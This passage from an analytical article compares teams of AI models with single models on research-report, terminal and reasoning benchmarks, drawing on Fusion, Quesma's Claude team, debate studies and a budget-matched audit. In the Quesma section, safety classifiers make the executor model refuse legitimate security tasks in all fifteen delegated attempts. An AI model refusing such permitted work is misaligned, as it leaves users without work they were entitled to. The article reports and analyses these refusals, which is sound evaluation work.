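TrustedRouter, a competitor of OpenRouter, repeated the Fusion test within days and published its code, the judge's instructions and a record of every run. Its results are therefore much easier to check than OpenRouter's, though TrustedRouter also sells access to models. In TrustedRouter's *New SOTA* (2026), a panel of five models with Opus 4.8 as the writer scored highest, at 70.6. The strongest single model, GPT-5.5, scored 63.0. TrustedRouter's judge graded each report once, whereas OpenRouter averaged three gradings.

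| Models | OpenRouter, May | OpenRouter, June | TrustedRouter, June |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 alone | 60.4 | 60.0 | 63.0 |
| Opus 4.8 alone | not tested | 58.8 | 60.7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro alone | 40.6 | 60.3 | 59.9 |
| Kimi K2.6 alone | 27.3 | 53.7 | 50.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash alone | 42.0 | 43.1 | 41.1 |
| Budget panel | 63.8 | 64.7 | 62.6 |

TrustedRouter's single-model scores were within four points of OpenRouter's June figures. Its test also supported OpenRouter's main finding that a panel of strong models, with Opus 4.8 as the writer, clearly beat each model alone. However, the budget panel scored 0.4 points below GPT-5.5 alone in TrustedRouter's test, after scoring 4.7 points above it in OpenRouter's.

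The choice of writer affected the score more than anything else TrustedRouter varied. When GPT-5.5 replaced Opus 4.8 as the writer for the five-model panel, the score fell from 70.6 to 62.2, with the panel's reports and the judge's analysis unchanged. A customer would have paid for five models and a judge and received a slightly worse result than GPT-5.5 produced alone.

OpenRouter's two sets of results also show how much a panel's apparent advantage depends on the single-model runs it is compared with. The budget panel beat its best member by 21.8 points in May but by only 4.4 in June, although the panel's own score had risen slightly. The lead shrank because DeepSeek V4 Pro, running alone, scored almost 20 points higher in June than in May. OpenRouter had added a tool for running commands between the two tests, but OpenRouter does not explain the size of the change. TrustedRouter's score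 for DeepSeek is close to the June figure, so the May test probably understated what the model could do alone.

Others have adopted the idea but added little independent evidence. The open-source project vLLM built a similar panel, but its *Beyond One Model* (2026) cites OpenRouter's scores and presents none of its own. TokenRhythm, which makes a competing system, did run DRACO, and *Agentic Routing* (2026) reports that TokenRhythm's team of models beat Fable 5 by 2.03 points at a lower cost, while Sakana's Fugu-Ultra scored only 46.7. That score is weak evidence against Fugu-Ultra because it comes from a competitor, but it gives no reason to think that Fugu-Ultra's benchmark results carry over to research reports.

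### What the grading rewards

DRACO rewards coverage. About 35 of the 39 criteria in an average rubric give points for something the report contains, and a merged report can earn points for material from several drafts. If two drafts each independently contain 60% of the required facts, together they contain 84%.

The rubrics contain few penalties for factual errors, with an average of only 0.4 negative criteria for factual accuracy against 20.1 positive ones. Negative criteria in the other categories catch some further errors, such as unsupported claims, but a false statement that no criterion covers does not lower the score. A report that merges several drafts has more chances to include such a statement. These gaps weaken Thomas's argument that penalties for confident mistakes prevent a model from gaining points by writing at length.

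Length by itself does not seem to help. In the original DRACO test, OpenAI's research agent based on o3 wrote about 25,000 tokens per task and scored 52.1, while Perplexity's best agent wrote about 8,800 and scored 70.5. These are different systems, so the comparison does not show how writing longer reports would affect a single system's score. Neither OpenRouter nor Microsoft published the lengths of its reports.

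Good writing can also hide weak sourcing. *DREAM* (2026), a study of how to evaluate research agents, tested three open-source systems and found that they could write informative, readable reports, but two of them scored below 5 on its citation measure because they rarely linked a claim to a particular source. To check those reports, a reader would have to repeat much of the research.

Human experts helped write DRACO's rubrics, but a model graded the reports. Perplexity chose Gemini 3 Pro as its main judge after an internal comparison with human graders. Neither OpenRouter nor Microsoft mentions having experts read the finished reports, so nobody has shown that a lawyer or doctor would prefer the team's version.

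The choice of judge also affects the results. Perplexity graded the same reports with three models, and its best agent scored 70.5 with Gemini 3 Pro, 50.4 with GPT-5.2 and 75.5 with Sonnet 4.5. *DRACO* describes the ranking of the systems as stable across judges, and Thomas relies on this when he compares panels with single models. The top four systems do keep their order, but the gaps between them change. Perplexity's agent based on Opus 4.5 led plain Opus 4.6 by 7.4 points under Gemini 3 Pro, 0.6 under GPT-5.2 and 0.2 under Sonnet 4.5. Lower down, OpenAI's o3 agent beat plain Opus 4.5 by 5.4 points under Gemini 3 Pro and lost to it by 9.3 under Sonnet 4.5. Fusion's advantages are of a similar size, and OpenRouter published scores from only one judge.

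### What perfect selection could achieve

Fowler, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *The Capability Frontier*, estimated how well a group of models could do if its judge never overlooked a good answer. Most of the researchers work at Martian, which develops model routers. They ran 21 models ten times on every question in 16 benchmarks, covering programming, reasoning, medicine and other subjects. A program could check the answers to all the questions.

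Their first estimate is for a perfect router, which sends each question to the model most likely to answer it correctly. If μ_nl is the chance that model l answers question n correctly, the router's accuracy over N questions is

(1/N) Σ_n max_l μ_nl.

The perfect router averaged 88.8%, compared with 82.4% for the best single model on each benchmark. Averaged over the benchmarks, it made 54% fewer errors.

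The calculation has to correct for luck, because ten attempts give only a rough idea of a model's true success rate. Suppose two models each have a 50% chance of answering a question. After ten attempts each, the better of the two records will average about 59%, and a simple calculation would wrongly take that as the router's success rate. Fowler and colleagues estimated how this error shrinks as the number of attempts grows and adjusted for it.

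A perfect judge can do better than a perfect router because it chooses after seeing the answers. If every model makes k attempts, the judge succeeds whenever at least one attempt is right, which has the probability

1 − Π_l (1 − μ_nl)^k.

With one attempt per model, the average accuracy was 91.7%. With ten, it was 95.2%, and the number of errors fell by 82%. The paper's subtitle, *Benchmarks Miss 82% of Model Performance*, refers to this drop. Fowler and colleagues say the comparison matches costs, but according to their appendix, those 210 answers per question cost an average of about 55 times as much as the best single model. They also assume that the judge costs nothing.

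Lucky guesses also raise the perfect judge's score. On GPQA Diamond, one of the 16 benchmarks, the perfect judge scored 100% with one attempt from each model. Each question has four possible answers, so if 21 models guessed at random, at least one would be right 99.8% of the time, but only a judge that already knew the answer could tell which one.

A real judge can come close to this standard on programming tasks if it has good tests. With research reports, it has several plausible drafts and no answer key. When two drafts give different figures for a company's revenue, the judge has to look for further evidence or guess.

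Neither of these limits applies directly to Fusion, which builds a new report from parts of the drafts. The new report may be better than any of the drafts, but it can also repeat a false claim that appeared in only one. Because TrustedRouter has published the records of its runs, outside experts could count how often each happens.

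## An outside test of four Claude models on Terminal-Bench

Terminal-Bench 2.1 has 89 tasks, such as recovering a password or compiling software, and a program checks the results instead of a judge model. The agent types commands into the terminal of an isolated computer and gets credit only if the result passes every test. One task described in Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* (2026) is to train a model on Yelp reviews. The model file must be under 150 megabytes, and the model must reach 62% accuracy on reviews the agent has never seen.

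Companies also use this benchmark to promote teams. R&D World's *Agentic coding benchmark* (2026) lists OpenAI's launch scores of 91.9 for GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, which uses subagents, and 88.8 for GPT-5.6 Sol alone. Changing the harness can shift a score by more than that 3.1-point lead. OpenAI reported 88.0 for its older GPT-5.5, but the same model scored about 81 in the harness Anthropic used.

In August 2026, Quesma published a test of a team of AI models it had built. Quesma builds and audits benchmarks for coding agents, so it had no team product to promote. It also contributed tasks or reviews to a later version of Terminal-Bench. The team scored lower than its orchestrator does alone and cost about twice as much.

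### Four models with bare instructions

The team ran in Claude Code, Anthropic's program for coding agents. Fable 5, the orchestrator, was told not to edit files or run commands that changed anything. Opus 5, the executor, did the editing, building and debugging. Sonnet 5, the verifier, compared the result with the task and reported what was missing. Haiku 4.5, the scout, could read the files but was told not to change them. None of the three workers had access to the orchestrator's conversation, so each depended on the brief it received.

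The instructions for each role were only a few lines long and contained no advice about the tasks. Quesma kept them bare because the single models on the public leaderboard run without custom instructions. If the team had received carefully written advice, a higher score could have come from either the advice or the teamwork.

This makes the comparison cleaner but also puts the team at a disadvantage, because Anthropic has had a long time to tune Claude Code for a single agent, while Quesma's team ran on its first set of instructions. The experiment therefore measures what a customer gets from a simple setup, and the same four models might do much better with a more refined one.

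### Seventh place at twice the price

The team made five attempts at each task, 445 in all, and succeeded in 78.0% of them. That success rate put it in seventh place on the leaderboard, where every other entry was a single model. The run cost $1,178.

Fable 5 alone in Claude Code led at the time with 83.8%, according to Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1*. This is the most informative comparison because the model and program are the same and the main difference is delegation. Vals AI has also run each of the four models alone in a simpler harness called Terminus 2.

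| System | Harness | Success per attempt | Cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quesma's team | Claude Code | 78.0% | $2.65 |
| Fable 5 alone | Claude Code | 83.8% | about $1.30 |
| Opus 5 alone | Terminus 2 | 84.6% | $0.89 |
| Fable 5 alone | Terminus 2 | 80.5% | $1.43 |
| Sonnet 5 alone | Terminus 2 | 74.5% | $0.53 |
| Haiku 4.5 alone | Terminus 2 | 43.8% | $0.36 |

Opus 5, the team's executor, also scored higher alone than the team did, at a third of the cost. The harness and possibly the reasoning effort differed, so this gap is less certain than the gap between the team and Fable 5.

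The exact rank means little because third to sixth place ranged only from 80.5% to 78.4%, a spread smaller than the margins of error of 2.3 to 2.9 points that Snorkel AI gives for those entries. The team trailed Fable 5 by 5.8 points, which is more than those margins, although a repeat of the run could shrink the gap.

### Why the security tasks failed

Three tasks failed on all five attempts because the executor never started them. Each time, Claude Code reported that it could not respond with Opus 5. One task involved a leaked secret and another a lost password. Quesma describes the third as blocking an attack on a web page, though its name, break-filter-js-from-html, suggests the agent has to get past a filter.

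Quesma then gave the three tasks to Opus 5 without a team, and it solved them in all six runs. Fifteen refusals with the team and six successes without it are very unlikely to be chance, so something about the team's setup caused the refusals. But the control is small, and it cannot show whether the orchestrator, its brief or the executor's instructions were responsible, because it removed all three at once.

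Opus 5's refusals, which Quesma attributes to delegation, more likely came from a safety filter separate from the model. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, automated classifiers check each request and everything the model reads for signs of offensive security work, such as writing exploits. Anthropic does not charge for a security request that a classifier blocks before the model has written anything, which fits Quesma's report that the refused turns cost nothing.

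Quesma suspects that the classifier blocked the brief but allowed the original task because an order to find a secret looks more suspicious without the context, which the orchestrator had removed. Quesma says it cannot prove this. Sending the orchestrator's exact brief to Opus 5 in a direct session would be a simple test.

A default setting in Claude Code could also have affected the results. It passes blocked requests to the older Opus 4.8, and Quesma does not say whether this happened in its direct runs. Quesma got the same refusal when it tried Opus 4.8 as the executor on one of the tasks, so caution specific to the newer model does not fully explain the refusals.

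Similar refusals occur elsewhere. In a post on Google's developer forum, *Agent subagent triggered false refusal for "vulnerability scanning"*, a user of Google's Antigravity says they asked the main agent to have a subagent look for bugs and security issues in their own web pages, and the subagent refused at once. Single agents have the problem too. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, several outside testers could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8. Delegating to a subagent adds another point where a filter can stop legitimate work.

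Quesma estimates that the team would have scored 80.5% without the refusals, though fifteen more successes would give 81.3%. Either score would place the team about third, and both are below the score of Fable 5 alone.

### Did review make the work better?

The instructions described the verifier's job but did not require the orchestrator to use it. The orchestrator called the verifier in 76% of attempts, and these succeeded 91% of the time, compared with 43% for the rest. These figures imply an overall success rate of 79.5%, but the published rate is 78.0%, so at least one of the published figures is slightly off.

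Review was the strongest predictor of success, as Quesma says, but it may not have caused that success. The orchestrator asked for a review when the work looked finished, and an attempt that ran out of time or went badly wrong might never have reached that point. In that case, reviewed attempts would have had a high success rate even if the verifier had approved everything. The 15 refused attempts probably also belong to the unreviewed group, whose success rate rises to about 50% without them.

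Quesma does not report how often the verifier found a real fault that the executor then fixed, which would be a better measure of the verifier's value.

It does argue that compulsory review would have made first place possible. The team needed 26 more successes to match Fable 5's 83.8%. About 61 unreviewed attempts failed, or 46 excluding refusals. Review would have had to turn more than half of those 46 into successes, which is a lot to expect of Sonnet 5, a weaker model than the executor it was checking. If Quesma had also eliminated the refusals, fixing 11 of the 46 would have been enough. That seems possible, but confirming it would require a new run.

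### Did extra handoffs cause failures?

Attempts with three to five handoffs succeeded 90% of the time and cost $2.41 on average. Those with six or more succeeded 50% of the time and cost $9.51 on average. Quesma concludes that the orchestrator was no longer making progress and was delegating the same work again, and recommends capping the number of handoffs.

The causation could easily run in the other direction. When a task is hard, the first solution often fails and the orchestrator sends the executor back to try again, which adds handoffs. A cap of five handoffs would save money on such attempts, but half of them eventually succeeded, and the cap would turn many of those successes into failures.

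Quesma's existing records could help to separate these explanations, because the team solved 28 tasks on some attempts and failed them on others. Comparing attempts at the same task would remove differences in difficulty between tasks, although an attempt that starts badly would still tend to involve more handoffs. Running the same tasks with and without a cap, or with and without compulsory review, would settle which explanation is right.

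### Where the money went

Opus 5 accounted for 58% of the bill, or about $680. Quesma says that it had put its most expensive model in the job that produces the most text. Opus 5 cost the most in total, but its price per token is half that of Fable 5, the orchestrator, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic claims its new Claude Opus 5 delivers near Fable 5 performance*.

Quesma's remedy is to have Sonnet 5 or Haiku 4.5 do most of the work and keep Opus 5 for the hard parts. According to Vals AI's figures, Sonnet 5 costs about 40% less per task than Opus 5. If the same saving applied within the team, the bill would fall by roughly a quarter, to about $900. Haiku 4.5 costs even less but solves fewer than half of the tasks by itself.

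The three roles other than the executor cost about $495 in total, while Fable 5, the team's orchestrator, completed the entire benchmark alone for around $590. Even with a free executor, the team would have cost only about $95 less than Fable 5 alone. This is hard to reconcile with Quesma's claim that the expense came from how it assigned the models and not from orchestration itself.

The most expensive quarter of attempts accounted for 57% of the total cost, and a single attempt at a cell segmentation task cost $23. Failed attempts cost $3.60 on average, compared with $2.52 for successful ones, and took 26 minutes instead of 19.

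### One success, or five in a row

The team succeeded on 78% of single attempts, and Quesma reports that it solved 93% of the tasks at least once in five attempts. Quesma does not give the consistency rate, but it can be calculated from the other counts. There were 28 tasks with mixed results, four that the team tried but never solved, and the three refused tasks.

| Result over five attempts | Tasks | Share of 89 |
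|---|---|---|
| Solved every time (derived) | 54 | 61% |
| Solved sometimes | 28 | 31% |
| Never solved, because of refusals | 3 | 3% |
| Never solved for other reasons | 4 | 4% |

The published 93% differs slightly from the task counts, though not enough to matter here. Seven of the 89 tasks went unsolved, so the team solved 82 at least once, which is 92%. A figure of 93% would require 83 solved tasks and would put the consistency rate at 62%.

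The 54 dependable tasks account for 270 of the team's 347 successes. On the 28 mixed tasks, the team succeeded in 77 of 140 attempts, or 55%. If it had had a 78% chance of success on every attempt at every task, it would have solved only 29% of the tasks five times in a row.

Quesma concludes that reliability limited the team more than ability did. The 93% figure supports this, but a customer benefits from it only if they can tell which attempt succeeded. The leaderboards do not show how often Fable 5 alone solves a task five times in a row, so the experiment does not show whether teamwork made the results more or less consistent.

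The four remaining tasks included compiling CompCert, a C compiler, and writing two interpreters for MIPS processors. Quesma describes these tasks as out of reach, which was true for this team, but Terminal-Bench (2026), the announcement of version 2.1, states that every task in that version has been solved.

### Would a better setup win?

Quesma still thinks orchestration is worthwhile, because it attributes all four problems to its own setup rather than to the models' abilities. Its best evidence is that the team's success rate fell only from 85% on easy tasks to 79% on medium ones and 76% on hard ones. If coordination had broken down on harder tasks, the rate would probably have fallen further.

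However, Quesma gives no such breakdown for a single model, whose scores might decline just as gently. The hard tasks are also no longer very difficult. Fable 5 alone in Claude Code scored 33.8% on Terminal-Bench 3.0, a newer version with 74 tasks, compared with 83.8% on version 2.1. It is unknown how the team would behave on tasks as difficult as those in version 3.0.

Quesma said its next experiment would be a rerun with a cheaper executor. As of early December 2026, it does not appear to have published the results.

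The closest substitute is a test by GitHub, which sells the coding assistant Copilot. GitHub's *Project HydraFusion* describes a system that picks one of three fixed procedures for each request. The first uses a single model. The second tries a cheap model and calls a stronger one if the result fails a check. In the third, one model writes a draft, a model from a different family reviews it, and the draft is revised once. The software therefore guarantees a review in the third procedure and limits the number of steps, much as Quesma recommends.

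On Terminal-Bench 2.1, HydraFusion beat Opus 5 by 4.9 points at an estimated 67% lower cost, but GitHub had repeatedly adjusted the system on this benchmark and published the best configuration. GitHub had also tuned HydraFusion on two other coding benchmarks, where it scored 1.5 and 0.1 points below Opus 5 and cost 36% and 65% less. These results support Quesma's view that a better setup can make a team much cheaper, but they are weaker evidence that it can improve the team's work.

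A newer result is more favorable to teams on quality. On Terminal-Bench 4.1, whose makers keep updating the tasks, Snorkel AI lists Copilot Fusion first with 71.2%, ahead of Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 at 65.8% each. Judging by its name, Copilot Fusion may be a successor to HydraFusion. If so, a carefully configured team now outscores the best single models on a harder version of the benchmark on which Quesma's team fell short.

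## Teams compared with single models on the same budget

Few of the tests described so far gave the single model as much computation as the team. A team that makes ten model calls has ten chances to find the right answer, so if it beats a model that made one call, the extra attempts may account for the whole difference. Many other tests have given the single model extra attempts or the same budget, mostly on questions with short answers.

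### A vote before the debate and a vote after it

In *Debate or Vote* (2025), Choi, Zhu and Li separated the effect of extra attempts from the effect of discussion. Five copies of a small open model answered each question, then debated it and revised their answers over two rounds. The researchers took one majority vote on the first answers and another on the final ones. They tested Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B on seven benchmarks, including arithmetic, medicine and formal logic.

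Averaged over the 14 combinations of model and benchmark, a single run scored 67.0%, the debate 71.5% and the vote without a debate 74.7%. The vote on the agents' first answers added about 7.6 points to the single-run score, and the discussion then took away about 3. Someone who compared only the single run with the debate would see a gain of 4.5 points and miss that loss. The vote also needed less computation, because it used only the answers that the agents had written before the discussion began.

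The debate scored lower than the vote on average, but it did better in six of the 14 combinations, and a single combination, Qwen on arithmetic, accounts for about half of the average gap. Qwen scored 99% there with the vote and 76% with the debate. Without that result, the debate trails by 1.6 points. The data therefore show that discussion did not help on average, but they are weaker evidence that it did harm.

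Choi and colleagues also give a mathematical reason why discussion might change nothing on average. In their model, each agent has a weight for every possible answer and chooses among the answers in proportion to those weights. Whenever a peer gives an answer, the agent adds one to that answer's weight. If every agent starts with a 60% belief in the right answer, then on average 60% of the answers it reads will be right, so its expected belief stays at 60%. Mathematicians call such a process a martingale. This result depends on right answers being no more persuasive than wrong ones. Debate results improved when the researchers gave correct answers more influence.

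### How many single answers a debate costs

Five votes are far fewer than a single model could cast with a debate's budget. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, gives a formula for the number of independent answers that use as many tokens as one debate:

k = KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r

Here K is the number of agents, T is the number of rounds (including the first, in which the agents answer alone), and r is the answer's share of the tokens in a single attempt (prompt plus answer). The first term covers the KT calls themselves. The second covers the answers of the other K − 1 agents, which each agent reads in every round after the first.

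With five agents, two rounds and r = 0.5, the formula gives 10 + 10 = 20 answers. If the prompt and each answer are 400 tokens long, a single attempt uses 800 tokens and the first round uses 5 × 800 = 4,000. In the second round, each agent's input also includes four answers, or 1,600 tokens, so the round uses 5 × 2,400 = 12,000. The total of 16,000 tokens is enough for 20 single attempts, which matches the formula.

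The debates that Choi and colleagues ran had three rounds by this count. At the same r, each debate would need the same budget as 35 single answers, seven times as many as the vote used. The budget needed grows faster if agents reread the whole discussion. With five agents and five rounds, it equals that of 65 single answers if agents read only the previous round and 150 if they read everything.

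The formula counts input and output tokens equally, but most providers charge less for input, and a debate's extra tokens are mostly input. If output costs three times as much as input, as it does with Sakana's Fugu Max, the two-round debate in the example costs as much as 15 single answers instead of 20.

### Why one model might be enough in theory

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, argue from information theory that a single model should do at least as well as a team on the same reasoning budget. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything the single model can see, including its own earlier reasoning, and M the messages that agents in a team pass to one another. The agents write M using only C, so M cannot contain any information about Y that is missing from C. The data processing inequality expresses this as

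I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M),

where I, the mutual information, measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another.

The lowest error rate achievable using C is no higher than the lowest achievable using M, because anyone who has C could write the same messages as the team and then answer from them as the team would. Someone who has only M can't always do as well as someone who has C, because a summary may omit something that the answer requires.

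The argument assumes a fixed reasoning budget and a single model that makes perfect use of its context, but real models overlook things in long texts. If C̃ is the part of the context that a model can use, the inequality allows M to contain more information about the answer than C̃. A team of agents that each read a short, relevant extract could then do better than the single model. The argument also doesn't cover an agent that runs a search or a software test, because the result adds information that was not in C.

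Another limitation is that models need computation as well as information. Written reasoning adds no information to a mathematics problem, yet it often helps a model solve the problem, and messages between agents might help in the same way. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proves a similar theorem for agents that all receive the same information, and points out that it does not determine whether debate or repeated sampling is better on the same budget, a question that requires experiments.

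### The test with equal thinking limits

Tran and Kiela tested Qwen3-30B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro. The questions came from FRAMES and MuSiQue, two benchmarks that require a model to combine several facts. A judge model compared each response with the known answer. They limited thinking tokens, the tokens a model writes while reasoning, not counting the prompt or the final answer. A single model could use the whole allowance in one call, while a team had to divide it among its members.

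The study tested five kinds of team. In the sequential team, a planner split the question into steps, workers handled them in order, and another model call combined the results. The subtask team worked on parts of the question in parallel. The role team gave the whole question to two solvers, a fact extractor and a skeptic. In the debate, two agents answered the question and criticized each other's answers. In the ensemble, several workers answered separately and a judge picked one answer. The table gives the average percent accuracy over the four models and two benchmarks.

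| Thinking-token limit | Single model | Sequential | Subtasks | Roles | Debate | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0 | 36.4 | 32.2 | 36.3 | 37.0 | 28.0 |
| 500 | 39.0 | 37.6 | 34.2 | 36.5 | 38.0 | 31.0 |
| 1,000 | 41.8 | 37.9 | 36.9 | 38.1 | 38.8 | 33.3 |
| 2,000 | 42.1 | 38.9 | 38.3 | 39.8 | 40.3 | 37.2 |
| 5,000 | 42.7 | 38.6 | 39.6 | 41.7 | 42.0 | 41.1 |
| 10,000 | 42.6 | 38.7 | 39.9 | 42.3 | 42.0 | 42.0 |

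With limits of 500 tokens or more, the single model had the highest average score. Its lead over the best team peaked at 3.0 points at 1,000 tokens and fell to 0.3 points at 10,000. With enough tokens, three of the five team designs nearly matched it. The single model's main advantage was that it needed fewer tokens, since it scored almost as well with a limit of 1,000 as the best team did with 10,000.

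Models often used far fewer thinking tokens than the limit allowed. On MuSiQue with a limit of 1,000, Gemini 2.5 Flash used about 260 per question when it worked alone and about 530 as a sequential team, but it answered more questions correctly alone (33.1% against 28.7%). The team considered about twice as many people, places and other entities, and it often drifted from the question. In 23 cases, the right answer appeared in the team's reasoning but not in its final response. The extra exploration sometimes helped, as the team solved 72 questions that the single model missed, but the single model solved 124 that the team missed.

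Teams did better at the lowest limit, but Tran and Kiela discount this result because 100 tokens are too few for useful reasoning. A more important exception is Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest model in the test. On MuSiQue, debate beat the single model at every limit from 500 tokens up, by an average of 3.8 points. Part of that lead arose because the single model tended to stop reasoning early. When the researchers instructed the single model to examine possible interpretations before answering, debate's average lead shrank to 1.6 points.

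The researchers also tested the prediction that teams do better when a single model cannot use its context well, by damaging the text given to Qwen3-30B. When they masked 70% of the tokens or replaced them with random ones, the sequential team beat the single model. At 30%, the single model was still ahead. These results fit the prediction, but few real documents are as damaged as those in the 70% tests. In the most realistic test, which added irrelevant sentences on similar topics, the single model stayed ahead throughout, though by less than with clean text.

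### The PACE audit of nine studies

To see whether other comparisons had been fair, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi reexamined the published tables of nine studies, including the two above. PACE, the method used for this audit, tracks six resources:

- thinking tokens
- all input and output tokens
- money
- elapsed time
- the number of independent attempts
- calls to tools and outside checkers

It compares each resource separately, because a saving in one does not cancel extra use of another.

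Under the PACE rule, a team gets credit for a gain only if it beats a single-model baseline that had at least as much of the chosen resources. If a baseline with no more of those resources at least matches the team, the rule excludes a gain from coordination. If the team beats only baselines that had less, the result is undetermined. In the test by Choi and colleagues, the vote used less of the resources than the debate, so the rule excludes a gain in the eight combinations where the vote did at least as well and leaves the other six undetermined.

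The nine studies contain 516 team configurations. The rule excludes a gain for 356 of them, credits one to 51 and leaves 109 undetermined.

Five of the studies compared their teams with both a single answer from one model and a vote over several of its answers. The teams beat the single answer in 123 comparisons, but did not beat the vote in 53 of these. In 38 of those 53, the team's lead over the single answer was small enough that chance could easily explain it, so it may never have been real.

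Teams scored 4.2 points lower on average than baselines with repeated sampling or a matched budget, and they did no better than the baseline in 74% of 474 comparisons. The average gap was 5.1 points where the baseline was repeated sampling, but only 1.2 where a resource was matched. The 1.2-point figure comes from two studies, the one by Tran and Kiela and one by Kim and colleagues on agents with tools, and it includes the 100-token runs, which favored teams.

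Some of the deficit may come from teams that worked badly. In one study, AgentVerse running a small Llama model scored 5% to 25% on six benchmarks where the same model alone scored 40% to 86%. Without that pairing, the average deficit falls from 4.2 to 3.6 points. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi did not search the literature systematically, and six of the nine studies set out to test claims about teams skeptically. The audit therefore can't show how often teams win in general, though it is enough to show that a team's lead over a single pass is poor evidence that coordination helps.

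### Stronger models and a team designed by experts

One of the nine studies, *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage* (Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues, 2026), used larger commercial models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. It tested six systems that design a team automatically, on tasks that included science questions, software repair and searches through a large collection of documents. A vote over five answers from one model usually matched or beat the teams, often at less than a tenth of the cost. The main exception was a set of very hard mathematics problems, where teams built from GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did clearly better.

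Many of the automatic designs amounted to repeated sampling. Seven of the 14 final designs from one system, AFlow, simply gave the model the same prompt three times and combined the answers. However, the comparison is somewhat biased toward the single model. According to Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, the study's table gives the best of several scores for the single-model baselines, and luck could inflate such a score by about as much as the average difference between the teams and the vote.

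A team designed by the researchers did far better. In an artificial finance task, a model had to search price tables to find when each investor could reach a target profit, and then name the winner. GPT-5 scored 57.0% working alone, with a vote among five answers, and 96.5% in the team, at a similar cost. In the team, one model turned the question into a structured plan, others extracted prices and did the calculations, and an ordinary program made the final comparison. The single model had no such program, so the experiment does not show how much of the gain came from dividing the work and how much from the code.

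### The study that favored teams

*Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues, 2026) is the only study in the audit in which teams did better on average than repeated sampling or a single model on a matched budget. It tested copies of Llama 3.1 70B on 1,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects. A single answer scored 64.3%, the best vote 68.7% and the best debate 70.0%. The highest score, 71.4%, came from a mixture-of-agents, in which several copies answer, a second layer of copies reads all the answers and writes new ones, and after a few such layers one copy writes the final answer.

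Wunderlich and colleagues estimated running time instead of counting tokens, which helps explain their different result. Under their formulas, writing a token takes about 12 times as long as reading one, because the computer can read a whole prompt at once but has to write one token after another. By this measure, the five-agent, two-round debate in the earlier example is equivalent to 11 or 12 single answers, compared with 20 when all tokens count equally. A team that is efficient for someone running an open model on their own computers can therefore be wasteful for someone who pays by the token.

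The leads are also small. Each score has a margin of error of about three points, and the researchers picked the best of many configurations using the same questions they reported results on. A mixture-of-agents has more settings to vary than a vote, so it has more chances of a lucky score. But the vote had stopped improving at about ten answers, while the mixture-of-agents was still improving at the largest size tested, so more votes alone would probably not have closed the gap.

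Sajjadi Mohammadabadi compared both team designs with repeated sampling on an equal token budget, using 250 MMLU-Pro questions and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. The mixture-of-agents scored 7.2 points lower than repeated sampling. Debate scored 1.5 points lower, with a 95% interval from 6.5 points below to 3.5 above. A small model may be worse at merging answers, so these scores do not refute the result with the larger model.

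Switching to a better model can improve results more than either method. In tests by Wunderlich and colleagues, a single answer from the 70B model scored 64.3%. No arrangement of the 8B model reached 53%, although some used more computation than that single answer. Jwalapuram and colleagues found that GPT-5 with a simple vote beat the most elaborate teams built from the older GPT-4o while using less than half as many tokens.

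### Which teams these tests leave out

Most of this evidence comes from debates and similar exchanges about short questions, in which every agent received the same information. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also gave five agents a task in which each saw only some of the clues. Debate scored 18.2%, compared with 1.0% for a vote that used almost as many tokens. But guessing would have scored 25%, and a single copy of the model with all the clues scored 92.5%. The model, again Llama 3.1 8B, was evidently too weak at sharing clues for this test to show what a capable team could do.

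Only 62 of the audit's 474 comparisons involve software or web tasks, and 18 of those use 20 tasks each. Teams trailed by 7.5 points on average in the 35 software comparisons, so this limited evidence does not favor them. None of the 474 compares a panel of different models with a vote among those same models, or with the panel's best member, at equal cost. The audit therefore does not directly test mixed teams of current models with tools, such as Fugu-Ultra and Fusion.

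A majority vote can't serve as the baseline for a research report, because no two drafts will be identical. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi suggests comparing an elaborate team with several independent drafts and one more model call that reads them all and writes the answer. OpenRouter's test of Opus 4.8 fused with itself came close to this.

None of the nine studies controlled for elapsed time either. Agents working in parallel might finish a long job sooner than a single agent, and a customer with a deadline might pay extra for that even if the result were no better.

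## Which tasks gain from being divided among agents

Most tests that gave teams and single agents equal budgets used short questions, which left little work to divide. Tasks that use tools leave more to divide, since three agents can search three sets of documents at once. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared teams with single agents on such tasks. The team's success rate ranged from 81% higher to 70% lower than the single agent's, depending on the task and the team's design.

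### Gains on financial research, losses on planning

Kim and colleagues used models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, ranging from small ones such as GPT-5 nano to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They built four kinds of team:

- Independent: three agents work separately, and the software joins their outputs without comparing them.
- Orchestrated: an orchestrator directs three workers over up to five rounds.
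- Debate: three agents exchange messages over three rounds.
- Hybrid: an orchestrator directs the workers, who can also message one another.

The table gives the average percentage of tasks solved.

| Benchmark and subject | Single agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent, financial research | 34.9 | 63.1 (orchestrated) | about 55 (independent) |
| BrowseComp-Plus, web research | 31.8 | 34.7 (debate) | about 21 (independent) |
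| WorkBench, office tasks | 62.9 | 66.4 (debate) | about 56 (independent) |
| Terminal-Bench, command-line tasks | 34.4 | 35.0 (independent) | 27.8 (orchestrated) |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repair | 52.2 | 51.1 (hybrid) | 44.4 (independent) |
| PlanCraft, planning in Minecraft | 56.8 | 34.6 (hybrid) | 17.0 (independent) |

The financial questions divide naturally. In one example, one worker read news and regulatory material, another read company filings, and a third looked at operations, and the orchestrator combined their findings. A single agent went through its sources one after another and covered less.

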